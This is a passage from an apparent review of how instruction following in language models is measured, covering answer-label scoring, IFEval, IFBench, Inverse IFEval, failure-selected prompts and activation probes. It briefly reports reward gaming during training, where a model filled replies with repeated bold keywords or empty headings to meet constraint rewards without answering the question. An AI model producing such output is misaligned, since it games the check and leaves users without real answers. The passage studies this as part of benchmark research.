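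The results also vary greatly between models. Eight of the 20 models account for about 18 points of the 21-point gap between the average scores for numbers and letters. The gap therefore mainly reflects severe problems in some models rather than a moderate weakness in all of them. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, scored nearly the same with numbers (79.6%), letters (79.9%) and Roman numerals (78.7%).

Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 was tested both in this study and by Wang and colleagues. Under exact match, it scored 43.0% on MMLU with letters and 56.5% with numbers. When Wang and colleagues read its answers from the text, it scored 53.6% with letters. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and numerical precision, but it suggests that exact match may account for much of the model's lower score with letters.

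Compression is a less likely explanation. To fit the models on one graphics card, the researchers stored each parameter in four bits. They used the same compressed models for all three label styles, so compression alone can't explain the differences between styles. It could still have made some formats less reliable, and the study has no full-precision results to rule this out. In separate tests with one 4-bit method, Verma found that Qwen3-14B's MMLU score fell only from 76.9% to 76.2%, while Mistral-7B's rose from 51.0% to 55.9%. These scores measure accuracy on questions and don't show how compression affects label formats.

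Removing the instruction from the prompt had a larger effect. It lowered average MMLU scores by 1.9 points with numbers, 5.7 with letters and 10.8 with Roman numerals, though the drop for letters was not statistically significant. OLMo-2-32B's score fell by 36 points with letters. This is evidence that some models had been using the instruction. But without it, a model has no particular reason to reply with only a label, and exact-match scoring penalises fuller answers.

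Three solved examples helped some models considerably. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B gave a permitted letter in 15% of replies without examples and 79% with them. It could evidently produce the format, but often didn't when given only the instruction. Across all 20 models, however, the examples produced no statistically significant improvement. The April 2026 version of *The Atomic Instruction Gap* attributes the pattern partly to biases in how models split text into tokens and generate replies.

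The experiments support the claim that many small and mid-sized open models from 2023 to 2025 often gave the wrong kind of label or added something to it. This is narrower than claiming that the models generally fail to follow simple instructions. These label errors matter to a developer whose program accepts only a bare letter, but we can infer less from them about whether a model understood that it had to choose one of four options.

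### Picking a wrong option by chance

Restricted first-token scoring creates a different problem when the instruction is to pick a wrong option. Farajidizaji and Raina used it for this task so that differences in formatting could not affect the results. But under this method the model cannot give an invalid answer, and three of the four possible answers count as obeying, so a random choice satisfies the instruction 75% of the time.

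Their Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR) therefore combines habit with guessing, but it still sets a lower limit on habit. Suppose that, on the items it solves under the usual instruction, a model gives its usual answer out of habit on a share h, guesses among all four options on a share g, and obeys on the rest. Then

IFFR = h + g/4.

Since g can't exceed 1 − h, the smallest share of habitual answers that could produce a given IFFR is

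h ≥ (IFFR − 1/4) / (3/4).

The smallest Qwen3.5 model had an IFFR of 95.7% on one reading test, which implies that it gave its usual answer out of habit on at least 94% of the items. For the 9-billion-parameter model, with an IFFR of 25.1%, this lower bound is almost zero. The sentiment task has two labels, so the bound there is (IFFR − 1/2) / (1/2).

Guessing also affects which items count as solved. A model that knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses on the other 60% will get a quarter of its guesses right, so its score will be 40% + 15% = 55%. About 27% of the items it appears to have solved will be lucky guesses, and its IFFR will include them.

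One remedy is to choose a scoring rule under which random answers earn nothing. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) borrows such a rule from educational testing. The model lists options it believes are wrong. With n options, it gains 1/(n − 1) points for each wrong option it eliminates and loses 1 point if it eliminates the right one. If it eliminates one of four options at random, its expected score is

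(3/4) × (1/3) − (1/4) × 1 = 0.

A model that always eliminated one wrong option would score 1/3, and one that kept naming the right option would score −1. On average, the rule therefore distinguishes guessing from both following the instruction and answering out of habit.

The study applied several such schemes to 31 models. Asking for eliminations changed the models' ranking more than rewording the ordinary question did. The instruction and the scoring rule changed together, so the ranking doesn't show which mattered more. The researchers also checked whether models eliminated an option they had chosen as correct under the ordinary instruction. Smaller models and those without reasoning tended to contradict themselves this way more often, which resembles the effect of size on IFFR.

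First-token scoring also makes a reversed task harder because the model can't write out its reasoning before answering. One of Farajidizaji and Raina's instructions is to determine the correct option and then select another. A model might write "The correct option is B, so I choose C". Restricted scoring would ignore this sentence and compare only the probabilities left on the four letters at the first position. The instruction to reply with a single letter makes such replies less likely, but option mass, the total probability on those four letters, would show how often they occurred.

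### When no option is right

When a question has no right option, scoring the answer depends partly on a judgement about what the model ought to do. One experiment in the Atomic Instruction Gap study removed the text of the answer options and left only their labels, but models still had to pick the "correct" option. Their average score was 23.3% with numbers, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but only 13.9% with letters and 13.0% with Roman numerals.

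If a model gives a bare permitted label in a share v of its replies and chooses those labels without any information about the answer, its expected score is v × 25%. An average of 13.9% therefore corresponds to a bare label in about 56% of replies. The scores below chance show how often the models gave a bare label, not how well they chose. The 2026 version of *The Atomic Instruction Gap* states that a model should select a label even when all four options are empty, rather than abstain or refuse. Yet a person who saw four empty options might reasonably point out that the text was missing.

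In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) made the opposite choice. They gave models easy addition problems with two wrong answers, such as "What is 0 + 0?" with the options 1 and 4, and told them to "Respond solely with A or B". They counted a reply as successful if the model gave the correct sum or pointed out that neither option was right. A model failed if it followed the instruction and chose a letter.

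The table shows how often four of the models rejected both options. In two of the conditions, the prompt also warned that the answer might be missing or required the model to choose exactly one option.

| Model | No further instruction | Warned that the answer may be missing | Told to choose exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1% | 99% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 42.5% | 100% | 91.5% |
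| Qwen2-Math-7B, before instruction tuning | 99% | 100% | 95.5% |

All four models got at least 94% of the additions right when one option was correct, so they could do the arithmetic. When they were told to choose exactly one option, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worst by the researchers' standard and Qwen2-Math did best. If the models were scored on obedience to that instruction instead, the order would be reversed.

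Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed two of the three conditions under this scoring, but its behavior depended closely on the instructions. It chose an option when told to and rejected both when warned that the answer might be missing. This is arguably better evidence of instruction following than rejecting bad options under every instruction.

Góral and colleagues argue that training models to be helpful can weaken their willingness to question a flawed request. Without a warning, Qwen2-Math rejected the options 99% of the time before tuning and 16% after. That drop fits their argument, but it would also occur if tuning had taught the model to obey "Respond solely with A or B". In a further test, also without a warning, removing that sentence raised the rejection rate from 9% to 84%. This suggests that the format instruction had prevented many rejections.

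The method for reading replies also affects the results here. For harder cases, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo classify each reply. If a model named a letter but then proposed a different answer, its reply counted as a rejection, whereas first-token scoring would have recorded the letter. Restricted scoring would have given every model zero, because the permitted labels included neither a refusal nor the correct sum.

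People, like language models, sometimes choose from a list that has no correct answer. In a human version of the test, 14 of 50 people never rejected the options on any of three trick questions, even though they could type their own answers. The model results date from August 2024, so current models may respond differently.

### What a sound study reports

Guo and colleagues recommend six checks for scores based on option probabilities:

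- The median option mass at the scored position. If it is below one half, then on at least half of the items the model probably wouldn't begin with a permitted answer.
- The most probable token at that position when the program considers all tokens. An answer letter where the prompt asks for a number may mean that the model is answering another question.
- The text that the model writes when nothing restricts it, which helps to explain an unexpected first token.
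- Whether the permitted answers begin with different tokens. In one test, adding a space before each of five ratings raised Qwen3-4B's option mass from almost zero to 0.994, but all five ratings then began with the same space token and the scores couldn't tell them apart.
- The last characters of the prompt. For two models whose chat formats had omitted the final space, the most probable first token was often just a space or line break.
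- The result with an answer stem, compared with whatever the score is supposed to measure. The researcher should repeat the other checks after adding the stem.

Studies that use written replies need to give the exact rule for extracting answers and test it on replies that people have labelled. They should also report how many replies reached the length limit, and count wrong choices, invalid labels and refusals separately. If a study combines these in one failure rate, readers can't tell whether a model chose the wrong option or only added a full stop to its answer.

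For a reversed task, the report should include the score that random choice would earn and the score of a model that always gave its usual answer. For questions without a valid option, researchers need to decide before testing whether a refusal counts as success. Scoring the same replies in two ways also helps, since a conclusion that changes with the scoring method may not be about the model.

The checks on option mass require the probabilities of particular tokens, which the developers of closed models often don't provide. For those models, researchers usually have to rely on the written replies.

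## Benchmarks built from rare instructions

Verifiable constraints avoid many of the problems of multiple-choice scoring because a short program checks the finished reply. They also make unusual instructions easy to test, since a new one needs only a rule and a program to check it. But once researchers publish the rules, developers can train models on them, and the instructions are no longer rare.

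### How IFEval became a training target

Each of IFEval's 541 prompts combines an ordinary request with one to three constraints, drawn from 25 templates such as a maximum number of sentences. Strict scoring checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks versions without the first line, the last line or some of the formatting, and accepts the reply if any version passes, so an opening line such as "Here is your summary" need not cause a failure.

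*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers responded to IFEval by working to improve instruction following, usually by generating training data for it. Many technical reports now have a section on this work. The developers of Nemotron-4 340B, for example, report combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's own list. By 2025, even some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on the benchmark. Such a score shows that a model can meet IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint, but it is weak evidence that the model can meet other kinds.

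### Fifty-eight new constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test models on unfamiliar constraints. It has 58 new constraint types, some suggested by people who use language models and others written to cover particular skills. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question, and another requires it to use every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!). The researchers attached one or two constraints to each of 300 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. They had kept these prompts out of the public release, so developers could not have trained on them. People then checked that each constraint suited its prompt.

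Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50% on IFBench in 2025. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints.

The gap can't all be due to overfitting, because IFBench is also harder. Its designers chose challenging constraints, and writing two statements for every question takes more planning than avoiding commas. A fair comparison would need new constraints as easy as the old ones, or human scores on both sets. The training results do show that many of the failures were not due to a fixed limit on the model's abilities.

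### Training on more constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraint types for training, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25. They then trained models on both sets using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses, a program scores each one by the constraints it meets, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. None of IFBench's 58 types appeared in training.

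The trained model started from an earlier version of Tülu 3, so the first row of the table is the right baseline for measuring the gain. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge the quality of responses to general requests, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 before constraint training | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% | 84.3% |
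| Tülu 3 as released | 82.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% | 87.6% |
| After constraint training | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% | 83.2% |

The paper's introduction gives the final IFBench score as 45.9%, which is the results table's figure for a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Training greatly improved performance on unseen constraints, but general quality fell. When GPT-4.1 judged how well responses answered the request itself, ignoring the constraints, it preferred those from before the training. One prompt asked what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, and required certain keywords, six highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The trained model ignored the shop and repeated the keywords in bold over and over. The reward covered only the constraints, so leaving the question unanswered did not lower it.

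Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a reward model's judgement of overall quality. If V is the reward for the constraints and S the quality score, the final reward F is

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or lower
- V if V is 0 or lower.

After 1,100 training steps, the model's AlpacaEval 2 score had recovered to 31.6%. It scored 86.1% on IFEval but only 30% on IFBench, so it had lost most of its gain on unfamiliar constraints.

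A model can score high on IFBench and still be a very poor assistant. The researchers also trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B directly, with a prompt format that encouraged it to reason. It scored 53.7% on IFBench but only 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3% on GSM8K. They attribute the two low scores to its lack of any other tuning.

### A general ability or a longer list?

Training on 54 constraint types might teach a model to follow constraints in general, or it might only teach it 54 separate skills. The IFBench results rule out the simplest version of the second explanation, in which the model improves only on the types it was trained on. Tülu 3's score on word-choice constraints rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, even though its training did not include those types.

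Other experiments show limits to this generalization. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on the same constraint types as the test but with different numbers, such as a limit of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20. These models consistently did worse than models trained on the test's own range, although a model that fully understood "at most N sentences" should handle any N equally well. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked as well as training on the test's range, or better. IFTrain's constraints also cover skills that many IFBench types need, such as counting, copying and formatting, so the 58 types are new combinations of partly familiar skills.

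In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gains extend beyond constraints that a program can check. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and, separately, on their own data, LIFT-Train. Each LIFT-Train task asks for a document on a given topic. Most tasks also supply an outline and attach each constraint to one section, such as "section 2.1 in French". Some constraints concern form, while others specify what a section must discuss, and another language model judges whether it does. A document that meets every formatting rule but has no useful content therefore receives almost no reward.

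| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

AdvancedIF and ComplexBench use instructions written by people and resemble neither training set. Training on IFTrain raised scores on IFBench by 16 points but slightly lowered scores on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench. Goldstein and colleagues emphasise that LIFT-Train raised scores on those two benchmarks, but changes of less than one point could easily be chance. The large gains are all on benchmarks that resemble the training data. This suggests that each kind of training taught a family of related skills, which is more than a list of constraints but much less than a general ability to follow instructions.

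IFTrain also shortened the answers. After 180 training steps the reward was at its maximum, and the median response to held-out prompts had fallen from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 the median was 18 words, and some replies consisted of empty headings or one repeated phrase. LIFT-Train did not produce this collapse, even in a version without outlines, so the reward for content probably helped to prevent it.

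Skills did transfer between two forms of the same task. A Qwen3-32B model trained only on prompts with outlines rose from 60.4% to 80.5% on prompts without them. Training on both kinds raised it to 89.6%, so training on outlines alone produced about two thirds of the gain from training on both. But both forms used the same types of constraint.

### Constraint scores in 2026

LIFT-Bench, the test that accompanies LIFT-Train, has 784 tasks. Goldstein and colleagues ran it on 17 models, including several from 2026. On prompts with outlines, GPT-5.5 averaged 96%, Kimi K3 95% and Claude Fable 5 88%. On those without outlines, where every constraint applies to the whole document, the same models averaged 71%, 84% and 65%, even though these prompts had far fewer constraints.

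Something other than general ability must be affecting these scores, so they may not show a weakness in following constraints across a whole text. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, also averaged 71% without outlines, the same as GPT-5.5 and more than Claude Fable 5, but only 59% with them. One possible cause is that some constraints conflict, since the program that generates the tasks doesn't check for this. An example in the paper requires a section in German that contains the word "tournament" at least three times, so a model that sensibly wrote "Turnier" would fail. The judging model also makes mistakes, with an F1 score of 0.73 against human judgements.

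IFBench scores have risen a great deal since 2025. In May 2026 Ai2, the research institute behind IFBench, published results from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.20 scored 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 77.1% and GPT-5.5 75.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Opus 4.7 was near the top of the company's overall index. Ai2 described IFBench as not saturated. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the index "due to saturation", because it no longer separated frontier models well enough, but continued to run it on new models. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' results page, *IFBench Benchmark*, is 83.3%, from Grok 4.3.

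These results are hard to interpret as progress on rare instructions. The constraints and their checking programs have been public since 2025, so developers can train on them, as they did with IFEval. The scores also cluster by developer more than by general ability. A member of Artificial Analysis's technical staff told Ai2 that precise instruction following overlaps little with what most labs train for and rarely improves as a side effect of work on coding or tool use. If that is right, IFBench partly measures how much a developer has trained for this kind of task.

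### Reversing the conventions of training data

IFBench tests constraints that models have not been trained on, whereas *Inverse IFEval* tests instructions that contradict their training, so it is a test of prior-conflicting instructions more than of rare ones. Experts wrote the first questions for each of its eight categories of reversed convention, and language models then generated up to 20 candidates for each combination of category and subject. Experts reviewed the questions that remained after automatic filtering.

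The final set has 1,012 items, half in English and half in Chinese, across 23 subjects. The table lists the number of items in each category and three models' 2025 scores on the English half.

| Category | Items | What the model should do | o3 | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 90 | Point out that a question is flawed | 56.7% | 34.8% | 5.9% |
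| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | Make a set number of mistakes | 88.4% | 35.7% | 56.6% |
| Code without comments | 198 | Write working code with no comments | 82.9% | 85.4% | 79.7% |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 82 | Avoid lists or paragraph breaks | 68.4% | 21.7% | 57.9% |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Get some easy questions wrong | 78.9% | 21.9% | 58.4% |
| Instructional induction | 154 | Answer a simple question that looks like a standard problem | 70.6% | 46.8% | 40.3% |
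| Mid-turn instruction modification | 108 | Ignore requests that the prompt later withdraws | 84.6% | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | Answer from a text that contradicts known facts | 82.1% | 51.9% | 68.5% |
| Overall | 1,012 | | 75.7% | 40.3% | 54.2% |

One prompt requires exactly three sentences on why we stop at red lights, with one typing error in the first, two in the second and three in the third. Another describes two people running the length of a 400-metre path at different speeds, and the model must say how far each ran. Both ran 400 metres, but the question looks like a standard problem about speed. A third supplies a passage stating that H. G. Wells wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, and the model must say who wrote it according to the passage.

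The results table seems to have two headings swapped. The published counts are 99 English questions for code without comments and 41 for formatting, but the overall scores match the category scores only if those counts are reversed. If the headings are swapped, Claude 4 Opus's 47% and GPT-OSS-120B's 72%, published as formatting scores, are scores for code without comments.

Language models graded the responses, and at first their grades agreed with those of human experts 88% of the time. The researchers then chose the best judging model and prompt for each category, which raised agreement to 98%. That figure may be slightly too high if they used the same responses to choose the judges and to test them.

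OpenAI's o3 had the best overall scores on Inverse IFEval in 2025, 75.7% in English and 76.5% in Chinese. In a comparison of 15 models, Qwen3-235B-Instruct ranked 5th on IFEval and 15th on Inverse IFEval. Its ability to meet familiar constraints evidently did not carry over to instructions that went against its training.

The newest developer-reported scores are in *Seed2.0*, ByteDance Seed's page about a model family launched around February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.9%, Gemini 3 Pro 79.6%, Seed2.0 Pro 78.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 72.4% and GPT-5.2 72.3%. These results are not independent, because ByteDance also led the development of the benchmark. They suggest modest progress over the best scores of 2025. No scores appear to be available for the leading models of late 2026.

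### What the failures consist of

In some of the published errors, a habit clearly overrode an instruction. When told to answer only one of five easy questions correctly, ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 answered all five correctly. GPT-OSS-120B gave a numbered list of high-protein foods when told to avoid bullet points, though a numbered list arguably isn't a bulleted one. A reader could also take the first prompt's wording, that the model "can only answer 1 correctly", as a prediction instead of a request.

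Other errors look like slips in a difficult task. Claude 4 Opus was asked to write a sentence with three typing errors and made four. When asked to add the letter "b" to the end of every word, it missed some words and added "tb" to one. Both outputs were clearly attempts to follow the unusual instruction.

The benchmark also includes question correction, which tests whether a model points out a flaw in a question instead of answering it as written. In one item, a cup of water weighs 150 grams, then 100 grams after someone pours out two thirds of the water. The model is asked for the weight of the empty cup, but the right answer, 75 grams, is not among the options. Claude 4 Opus worked out 75 grams, noted that it was missing and chose 45 grams. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but as in Góral and colleagues' experiment with missing answers, the model could have been trying to follow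 the multiple-choice format.

One item contradicts itself. To answer a later question, the model only has to copy the car's weight, 1,500 kilograms, from among many other figures in the prompt. But the prompt also says that the car accelerates from rest at 3 metres per second squared for ten seconds and covers 127 metres, when it would actually cover 150. Claude 4 Opus tried to reconcile the numbers and arrived at 91 kilograms. That weight is absurd for a car, but the contradiction makes the item a poor test of whether a model follows instructions.

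The creators of *Inverse IFEval* also sampled up to 32 responses to each item and counted the best one. Four of the five models they tested this way came close to 90% or passed it, which they take as evidence that the tasks are within the models' ability. This is a generous measure. A model with a 7% chance of success on every item would have a

1 − 0.93³² ≈ 90%

chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. So the result shows that the models can sometimes produce a suitable response, but they may still do so rarely.

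### Where reasoning helps and hurts

Reasoning before answering raised most Inverse IFEval scores. Qwen3-235B-Thinking beat the Instruct version by 14 points in English and 27 in Chinese. The two are separate releases, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. But Doubao 1.6 also scored highest with reasoning on and, in English, lowest with it off. Reasoning gives a model a chance to correct a first response that would break the instruction.

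On question correction, however, the Thinking version did worse than the Instruct version, scoring 5.9% against 34.8% in English. The smaller Qwen3-30B showed the same pattern, with 11.1% against 27.0%, and so did both sizes in Chinese. Perhaps the reasoning versions had a stronger tendency to pick one of the options, as Claude 4 Opus did with the cup of water.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, June 2026) made a cleaner comparison on IFEval by switching reasoning on and off in five Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, without changing the weights or the prompts. The scoring program checked only the final answer. With reasoning on, the share of prompts on which a model met every constraint fell by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points.

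Those averages are small because gains and losses on individual prompts largely cancel out. For the 14-billion-parameter model, reasoning turned failure into success on 4.8% of prompts (roughly 26) and success into failure on 5.4% (roughly 29). Across the five models, 10% to 20% of prompts changed result.

Senthil Kumar sorted the 25 constraint types by how reasoning affected performance on them. Performance mostly improved on the five "planning" types, which involve counting or coordinating parts of a response. It got worse on the nine "precision" types, which depend on an exact detail, so one stray punctuation mark can cause a failure. The other eleven types showed no stable pattern.

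These groups were chosen from the Qwen3 results, which partly explains the contrast within Qwen3. Four Hunyuan models, from another developer, provide better evidence when their results are split into the same groups. With reasoning on, their scores rose by 11 to 20 points on planning constraints and fell by 5 to 10 points on precision constraints. Overall, three of the four improved and one stayed the same, unlike any of the Qwen3 models. So reasoning seems to change which constraints a model fails, and the effect on its overall score depends on the model.

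Part of the loss on precision constraints comes from longer answers, which give more chances for a small mistake. Qwen3's loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2 when only pairs of answers with similar lengths were compared. This comparison leaves out the cases where reasoning changed the length most, so it gives only a rough idea of how much length matters.

Senthil Kumar also used another model to score how closely the reasoning text related to each constraint. For planning constraints, that score had almost no correlation with success (about 0.02). Average relevance was highest when the model failed with reasoning on but succeeded with it off. The scoring model was trained to rank search results, so it measures whether the reasoning discusses the constraint, not how good the reasoning is. Still, the results suggest that many of these failures happen when the model writes the final answer,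 after it has taken the constraint into account.

### Are the requests too artificial?

*Inverse IFEval* argues that users will always have rare needs that training does not cover, even if those needs are less extreme than its test items. The paper also compares the items to an IQ test. Both points respond to the objection that nobody needs a sentence with exactly three typing errors.

The comparison with IQ tests is only partly convincing. Those tests are informative because people who do well on one kind of item tend to do well on others, and because scores predict performance outside the test. On Inverse IFEval, doing well on one kind of item is only loosely related to doing well on others. For example, Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored slightly higher than o3 on code without comments, but less than a third as high on deliberately incorrect answers. The paper also doesn't show that models with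 low scores fail more of the rare requests that real users make.

The objection is also too broad, because several categories describe things people want. Programmers ask for code without comments, writers ask for prose without bullet points, and people often change their minds halfway through a request. A lawyer may need an answer based only on the contract, even if the contract contains an error. For these uses, the category scores are more helpful than the overall score.

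Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with IFBench, whose constraints can seem contrived because a program has to be able to check them. Many user requests, such as one for a gentler tone, have no simple check. A benchmark that relies on programs to check responses will therefore leave out a large share of rare instructions.

### Choosing instructions because models fail them

An alternative to reversing known conventions is to give many models the same prompts and look for prompts that most models fail. Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025) published results in *When Models Can't Follow* that could be used this way. On 14 October 2025, they tried all 331 models available through OpenRouter, which offers models from many developers. They then gave 20 prompts to each of the 256 models that could name the capital of France.

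The models passed 43.7% of the tests overall. Pass rates for individual prompts ranged from 2.7% to 80.1%, and five were below 10%. These five appear to be simple instructions that nearly every model fails to follow.

The prompts suggest other explanations. Ten of the 20 only ask the model to copy a given text, and two more include the expected output. The other eight require the model to work out the answer, and seven of them are among the eight prompts with the lowest pass rates. A prompt's rank therefore depends mostly on whether the model can copy the answer or has to work it out.

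| Task | Pass rate | Possible reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the vowels and space from a phrase, reverse it, add hyphens and change it to lower case | 2.7% | Five steps on single letters, which models read in larger tokens |
| Reverse the first five letters of "Richard", then add brackets and ":OK" | 7.8% | The same difficulty with letters |
| Subtract one diagonal of a small grid of numbers from the other | 12.5% | Unclear, since the sum is easy |
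| Remove duplicates from a list and multiply by position, with the result printed in the prompt | 16.8% | Format or extra text, since the model can copy the answer |
| Replace hyphens with line breaks, add a blank line and state the number of lines | 28.9% | Unclear whether the blank line and the final line count |

None of these failures clearly shows a model giving its usual answer in place of the requested one. The letter tasks are hard for many models however they are worded, and the study had no easier version to check whether the models could do them at all. The grid result is strangely low, so a grading fault is worth ruling out. The paper also gives two pass rates, 5.5% and 14.8%, for a task about removing words with repeated letters. It reports that some models failed to leave out spaces in the output, but the prompt contains no such instruction. A ten-second time limit may also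 have hurt slower models, although 99.4% of requests went through.

One Qwen model with reasoning passed all 20 tests, so every expected answer was possible to reach. Some prompts may still be ambiguous, because a model's interpretation can match the answer key by chance.

Invented figures show how selecting by failure distorts a benchmark. Suppose researchers write 1,000 instructions and keep the ones that a model fails.

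| Kind of instruction | Written | Failure rate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 850 | 2% | 17 |
| Clear but conflicts with a habit | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Too hard for the model | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Ambiguous or wrongly graded | 50 | 60% | 30 |

Only 20 of the 107 instructions kept (19%) conflict with a habit. That share is up from 5% in the original set, but 65% of the kept instructions are too hard, ambiguous or wrongly graded. A stricter rule, such as keeping only instructions that nearly every model fails, could raise that 65% further, because all models fail an item whose answer key is wrong.

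Researchers can remove most of the unwanted items with two checks. They can have several people carry out each instruction; if those people disagree about the right response, the instruction is probably ambiguous. They can also test task competence separately to identify the items that are too hard. Young and colleagues used neither check. Inverse IFEval used reviewers to check clarity but had no matching set of conventional requests to measure competence.

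Even a clean set of failures needs testing on new responses. If a model fails an instruction half the time, researchers will keep that instruction when the first attempt happens to fail, and the model's score will rise on the second attempt even though the model hasn't changed. The model they used to select the instructions will also tend to score lower than an equally good model they didn't use, because the benchmark consists of the first model's mistakes.

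## Measurements inside the model

Behavioural tests show how a model responds to an unusual instruction, but the same wrong reply can have different causes. When GPT-4 failed on the flipped inference labels, it may not have registered the new mapping, or it may have registered it and still produced the usual word. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for the difference in its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token.

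### What a probe detects

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. If h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, a linear probe estimates

P(property | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The model itself doesn't change. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property.

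High probe accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, points out that activations can include leftovers from earlier processing that no later step reads. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the probe may be too simple to find information that is there. A more complex probe, however, may infer features the network itself never uses, a risk that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses.

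Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this directly in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*. They gave models five kinds of yes-or-no question about a short text, such as whether it was grammatical, and trained probes to predict the right answer. Then they stopped every later token from drawing on the instruction. The models' accuracy fell by 58 points, but the probes' accuracy fell by only 0.8 points on the text's tokens and 3.0 on the reply's. The information needed for the right answer was still present, but the models no longer gave that answer. The models' accuracy had averaged about 66%, so it must have fallen to about 8%, far below what always answering "yes" would score. This suggests that most replies were probably no longer "yes" or "no".

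When Waldis and colleagues hid the instruction only from the text's tokens, accuracy fell by 4 points. The instruction therefore seems to act mainly while the model produces its reply, and to have little effect on how the model processes the text. Swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" similarly changed the reply's activations but left the text's largely stable. This fits the flipped-label results, where models classified a review correctly but then gave the usual word instead of the flipped one.

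Researchers can also check whether a model uses some information by changing its activations and watching the output. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations, could make three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters meet five simple constraints. The best steering method for each model worked 28% to 39% of the time, compared with 90% to 96% when the constraint was written in the prompt.

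Every steering method scored 0% on the constraint to end with "Hope this helps!", yet 650 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, perfectly separated the examples for this constraint. The paired prompts differed only in whether they contained the instruction, so a head could separate them just by detecting the extra sentence.

### One mechanism or several skills

The first of the four explanations of apparent success is that instruction tuning teaches a general ability. If so, a model might have one internal signal that its reply meets the request, whatever the request is. In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) looked for such a signal in three instruction-tuned models. Across nine tasks, the models had to write a set number of characters or words, include or avoid a given word, produce JSON, or match a given topic, sentiment, level of toxicity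 or level of formality.

The data for each prompt included replies that met the constraint and replies that didn't. Most of the wrong replies were good answers to a different version of the request, such as a 20-word sentence when the request was for five words. This kept the probes from just detecting bad writing. A specialist probe learned to tell right from wrong replies on one task, and a general probe learned from all nine tasks together.

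The table gives selected accuracies, averaged over types of probe, layers and positions in the text. Chance is 50%.

| Probe | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | 84% | 82% | 84% |
| Word count | 73% | 76% | 72% |
| Sentiment | 69% | 71% | 63% |
| Topic | 66% | 69% | 60% |
| Average of the nine specialists | 75% | 76% | 71% |
| General | 68% | 72% | 63% |

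According to the paper's abstract, general probes consistently do worse than specialists. On these averages, the general probe does worse than most specialists but beats the topic specialist in all three models. It also keeps about 60% to 80% of the average specialist's advantage over chance. That could mean the tasks share a good deal or that one probe learned several unrelated cues, and this comparison can't show which.

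The other tests are more informative:

- **Transfer.** Rocchetti and Ferrara tried each specialist on the other tasks. Llama's topic probe reached 78% to 87% on sentiment and word exclusion, but other probes worked only on their own task.
- **Removal.** They found the directions in the activations that one task's probe relied on, deleted them, and measured how much another task's probe suffered. The measure is (original accuracy − new accuracy) / (original accuracy − 0.5), so a fall from 90% to 70% scores 0.5. Most pairs of tasks showed little dependence, and deleting the general probe's directions hardly affected most specialists.
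- **Similarity.** They compared the directions for each pair of tasks. No two tasks used nearly the same ones, and the groupings differed between models.

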